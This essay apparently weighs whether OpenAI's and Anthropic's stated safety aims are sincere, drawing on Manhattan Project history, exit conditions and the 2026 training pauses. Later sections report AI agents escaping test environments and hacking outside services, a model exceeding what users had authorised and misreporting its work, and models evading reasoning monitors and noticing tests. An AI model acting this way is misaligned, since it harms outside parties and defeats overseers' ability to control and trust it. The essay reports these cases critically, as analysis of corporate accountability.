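Congress could settle the underlying disagreement by deciding whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or to kill without a human decision. A law would apply equally to every supplier's customers and have the democratic authority that a company's terms of use lack. Officials would have no reason to complain of a private veto, since "all lawful uses" would exclude whatever Congress had forbidden.

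## Testing a stated aim against conduct

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and believed that only the threat of immediate retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Their aim of deterring him no longer applied by the time they finished. According to Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the Germans practically abandoned their project as early as 1942. The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered.

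### Why Rotblat left and most others stayed

Joseph Rotblat thought of the atomic bomb in February 1939. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he says he tried to put the idea out of his mind, but worried that German scientists might not share his scruples. Once he was working on the American project, he began to doubt that his reason for joining justified his being there. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, he explains that he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

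*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes what changed his mind. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. At the end of 1944 he learnt that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

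According to the *CERN Courier*, few of Rotblat's colleagues questioned whether to continue, although they knew Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Rotblat asked why scientists who had joined mainly out of fear of Germany did not leave too. Most often they said they were curious and wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they debated how to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat adds that all these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

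These answers don't show that the original fear was a pretext. Many of the scientists had joined because of Germany and then found other reasons to stay. Conduct can also hide a person's sincerity. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving, so the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Anyone who saw him leave without knowing why would have missed the best evidence that he meant what he said about Germany.

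On 17 July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They wrote that they had worked on atomic power because they feared a nuclear attack, and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. They also thought that America's lead in atomic power gave it an "obligation of restraint".

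Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the *Szilard Petition* before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page on the petition. Saunders adds that Groves responded to the petition by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

### Written exit conditions

A justification that depends on a rival no longer holds once the rival stops being a threat. People may still have a good reason to continue, but they have to state it and defend it separately. The fear of a German bomb could not justify bombing Japan, which had no bomb to deter. Ending the war sooner was a different aim, and its supporters needed to weigh it against the deaths of Japanese civilians and the arms race that might follow. Leo Szilard's petition was an attempt to make Truman do this.

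Saunders wants anyone in a race to write down in advance when they would leave it and how. He gives two conditions for leaving. One is a lead so large that there is no need to go faster, and the other is a change in either competitor that makes it less important who wins. When either condition is met, an AI company could stop trying to make its models more intelligent and instead make products from its existing models and improve their reliability. He doesn't expect the company to shut down.

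Writing the conditions down matters because people's reasons change while they work. A physicist who signed a statement in 1942 saying he would leave if Germany gave up could still have stayed to see the test, but he would have had to admit he was staying for a new reason.

Exit conditions also depend on good information. Suppose the project's leaders had agreed to stop if two half-yearly reports in a row found no serious German effort. If the Germans gave up in 1942 and the reports were accurate, the project would have stopped in 1943. Rotblat didn't learn until late 1944 that the Germans had given up. Albert Einstein, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

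If you race without checking on your competitor, Saunders says, you are racing "your own shadow". He thinks Americans who want to race China should rely on people who track the construction of Chinese data centres, rather than on rough estimates of how fast China could build them. He also warns that a competitor close behind may have got there by copying, and so may be unable to overtake. A company that cites a rival should therefore say who last checked on that rival, and when.

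### Law, cost and stopping

Outsiders can't see what the leaders of an AI company want, but they can check what the law requires the company to pursue, what it does when pursuing its stated aim is expensive, and whether it stops when its reason for the effort no longer applies.

Outsiders can learn from a company's legal duties who can hold it to its purpose and what happens if it doesn't comply, but they can learn much less about what its directors will do where the law leaves the decision to them. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The law doesn't specify how much profit to give up for that purpose. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so the public can't, even though the purpose is supposed to benefit it.

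Giving up money is better evidence, because a company that sacrifices a billion dollars for an aim must value the aim or something that comes with it. But it is hard to find out what the company gets in return. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. This may well make the industry safer, but responsible practices also help Anthropic hire people its rivals want. Counting everything Anthropic spends on safety as a sacrifice would therefore overstate how much it gives up.

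The strongest evidence that a company's stated aim is sincere is that it stops when its stated reason for building AI no longer applies, since a company that cared only about money or prestige would have no reason to stop. Few organisations face that test, and some describe their aims so broadly that they never could. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that this is the reason to keep building it, but no event could complete that aim. A company that aims to prevent a particular rival from dominating the world could face the test, because people could recognise when the rival had fallen behind or agreed to limits.

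### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter included something close to a condition for leaving the AI race. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

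This promise was more specific than most because it named a probability, a period and an action. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival shared its values, and a company in a close race can easily persuade itself that its rival doesn't. Saunders thought the promise mostly unrealistic. It also works badly if two careful companies are equally close to AGI, since each would have to stop and assist the other.

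OpenAI and Anthropic were still in a "heated battle" for business customers in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI could say that nobody has yet met the condition for its promise to help a careful rival. It also defended continued competition in its November statement, arguing that competition drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is a serious argument, because two companies that merged their efforts might control a technology that nobody else could match. But it is an argument against the promise itself. If OpenAI now thinks that helping a careful rival would be dangerous, it should withdraw the promise or explain how it fits with the argument for competition.

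#### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that capped investors' returns, and in October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation without the cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors.

Critics see OpenAI as a charity that gave investors more of the gains once they looked enormous. OpenAI replies that frontier AI costs more than donors will give, and that a foundation with a large shareholding can do a great deal of good. After negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation also kept control, and directors must put the mission first in decisions about safety. Both accounts can be true, since the restructuring gave investors a stronger interest in growth while the safeguards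 preserved an enforceable legal duty. The most important test of OpenAI's aim is whether the foundation ever uses its power to stop something profitable.

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. A lawsuit like his is a poor test of an aim, whoever wins, because courts decide whether the person suing has an enforceable claim and brought it in time. A company can win on either point without anyone deciding whether it kept its promise. Musk also runs a competing AI company, so his motives are mixed, but that doesn't make his accusation false.

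#### The promise about critical risks

A better test of OpenAI's conduct is the commitment Saunders and his colleagues obtained from it not to release its most dangerous systems unless it could first lower the risk. In 2026 it released several models whose cyber capabilities reached its "Critical" level, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI can say it kept the commitment, which always allowed a release once safeguards had lowered the risk, but whether it did depends on how well the safeguards work. In its safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it had to adjust what the two GPT-6.2 models refuse after finding that people could get round their safeguards more easily.

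The people who argued for a commitment can also leave. Saunders wrote in 2024 that many, perhaps all, of those who spoke up with him in that discussion had since left the company. Their departure didn't cancel the commitment, but it left fewer people inside who remembered the reason for it and would object if somebody weakened it.

### Anthropic's changed commitments

Anthropic made its first model, Claude, in 2022 and initially used it for safety research rather than selling it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Some outsiders believed that Anthropic would stay just behind the frontier. They felt misled when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as better than its competitors' best models.

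Anthropic can fairly answer that it never published a promise to stay behind, and that *Core Views* also argued that safety research needs the most capable models. An impression is weak evidence of a broken promise, because people remember private conversations differently. Still, a company that benefits from an impression when it recruits staff or raises money has a duty to correct it. Amodei now describes the conflict openly, writing that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safety, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

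In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change makes sense if a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead, and Anthropic at least changed its rules in public. But the pledge was valuable because it applied even when it was hard to keep. Under the new condition, Anthropic doesn't have to pause when the race is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Outsiders also need to know how large a lead counts as significant and who measures it.

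#### The share offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest such offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its leaders now answer to many more investors, most of whom presumably bought the shares to make money. Selling shares makes a costly decision harder to defend inside the company, but it doesn't show that profit is the company's aim, since frontier AI is expensive.

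A stock market listing also gives outsiders better evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue. Prospectuses routinely list possible risks, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic will accept those losses. But a false statement to investors can lead to legal penalties, while one in an essay usually leads only to criticism. Investors who bought shares after reading the warning will also find it harder to complain later that they weren't told.

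A stated aim can also be tested against lobbying. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an immediate danger of killing or badly injuring over 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. Amodei asked for more in his November essay, where he wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

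The blog's author trusts the draft more than the essay because Anthropic wrote the draft for lawmakers. That is reasonable, though the draft may be a compromise that the company thinks Congress could pass. Two days after the Politico report, an Anthropic official said the company would change the language on state rules. The bill Anthropic supports next year will be better evidence than either document.

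### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both companies slowed some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (a stage in which a model improves by trial and error) on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and work on products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

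In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company repaired the weaknesses they found. It also cut its training environments off from the internet, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains.

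At the end of September OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done.

Anthropic's delay was different because, according to Amodei, no accident prompted it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development, from November to January so that it had time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

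| What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it meant to release (summer) | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models (September) | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
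| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model (November) | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects continued during the delay |

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much money and time these decisions took. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It gave no figures for either claim. Such losses are plausible, because expensive computers may stand idle while competitors keep working. But 11 days is a small part of the time it takes to develop a frontier model, and some of the work would have been necessary anyway.

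Anthropic also tested a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei calls the trial a first step and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

#### The replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1. According to the safety report quoted by Zvi, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

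OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, and it says it gave GPT-6.2 its strongest safeguards yet. But the results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with GPT-6.1, the version it replaced. GPT-6.2 may be much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted more of it the second time. OpenAI could show which by publishing the same tests for all three models.

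### How much a pause can show

A pause is evidence of a safety aim only if a company without that aim would have been less likely to pause. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company puts safety first or profit first. After a serious accident, a company that puts safety first will almost certainly pause, but so will most companies that put profit first, because another accident could bring lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. A delay that nobody demanded is less common in both kinds of company, but much rarer in the second. These invented probabilities show the difference:

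| Decision | Chance if safety comes first | Chance if profit comes first | Observer's confidence in a safety aim if the company pauses | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing after a serious accident | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Delaying a model without any accident | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

The observer started at 50%, so a pause after an accident barely changes her mind. A refusal to pause would have changed it much more. OpenAI's pauses are therefore mainly evidence that it is not reckless. They were still right, and people near a dangerous system are safer when its owner shuts it down, whatever the owner's reasons.

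OpenAI denies that its August measures were only a response to the attack on Hugging Face. It described them as part of a general tightening of standards as models improve, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lends this some support, reporting that the pause also followed early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, which OpenAI had defined years earlier. A company that acts because a model reaches a threshold it set in advance gives better evidence of its aim than one that acts because the press has discovered an accident. In August both triggers came within a few weeks, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

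Abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra also had commercial advantages. A business doesn't want to give its accounts to a system that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Withholding the model protected OpenAI's reputation with the customers it most wanted, while the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The decision would be stronger evidence of concern for safety if the fault had endangered only strangers and customers had still wanted to buy the model.

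#### Anthropic's unforced delay

Anthropic's delay should count for more by the table's reasoning, because no accident forced it. Tech Trenches gives several reasons to hesitate. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, which Amodei announced as a safety measure 11 days after the share sale. The company also kept releasing products throughout the autumn, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

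The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because Anthropic would have risked legal trouble by inventing it. How much the delay cost the company is less certain. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The essay was about slowing down, but it also showed investors how useful Claude was. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell because investors noticed a passage about how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software with its own.

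The reasons for the delay are also mixed. Protecting a model against theft prevents criminals and foreign governments from misusing it, but the model is also Anthropic's most valuable property, which any company would guard. Moving more than 100 people away from making models more capable is better evidence of the stated aim, because they would probably have earned the company more money where they were.

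Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. If so, Anthropic gave up more in this earlier delay than in the six-week one. But Mythos attracted enormous attention while few people could use it, which may have made up for part of the loss.

#### Checking the next pause

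Most of these doubts arise because each company decides when to stop, when to resume and what to tell the public. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, so for three weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether the pause had ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

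Evaluators inside a company could record when training was due to start, what the company said it was waiting for, and whether that happened. They would need to see the relevant plans and systems, but thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-level access that both promised. The companies have real secrets to protect, but an evaluator can confirm a date or a completed repair without publishing those secrets.

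OpenAI will publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although competitors could learn from it. If other companies did the same, each would have a better idea of how close the race was, which is what Saunders asks for. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, but it has not yet said what level of perplexity would make it stop.

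Amodei's promise to stop if nobody can build AI safely is just as vague. But Anthropic has also said it will extend its delay if security and alignment aren't good enough by January. Outsiders could test that promise if, before the deadline, Anthropic published the improvements it requires and let an evaluator report whether it had made them.
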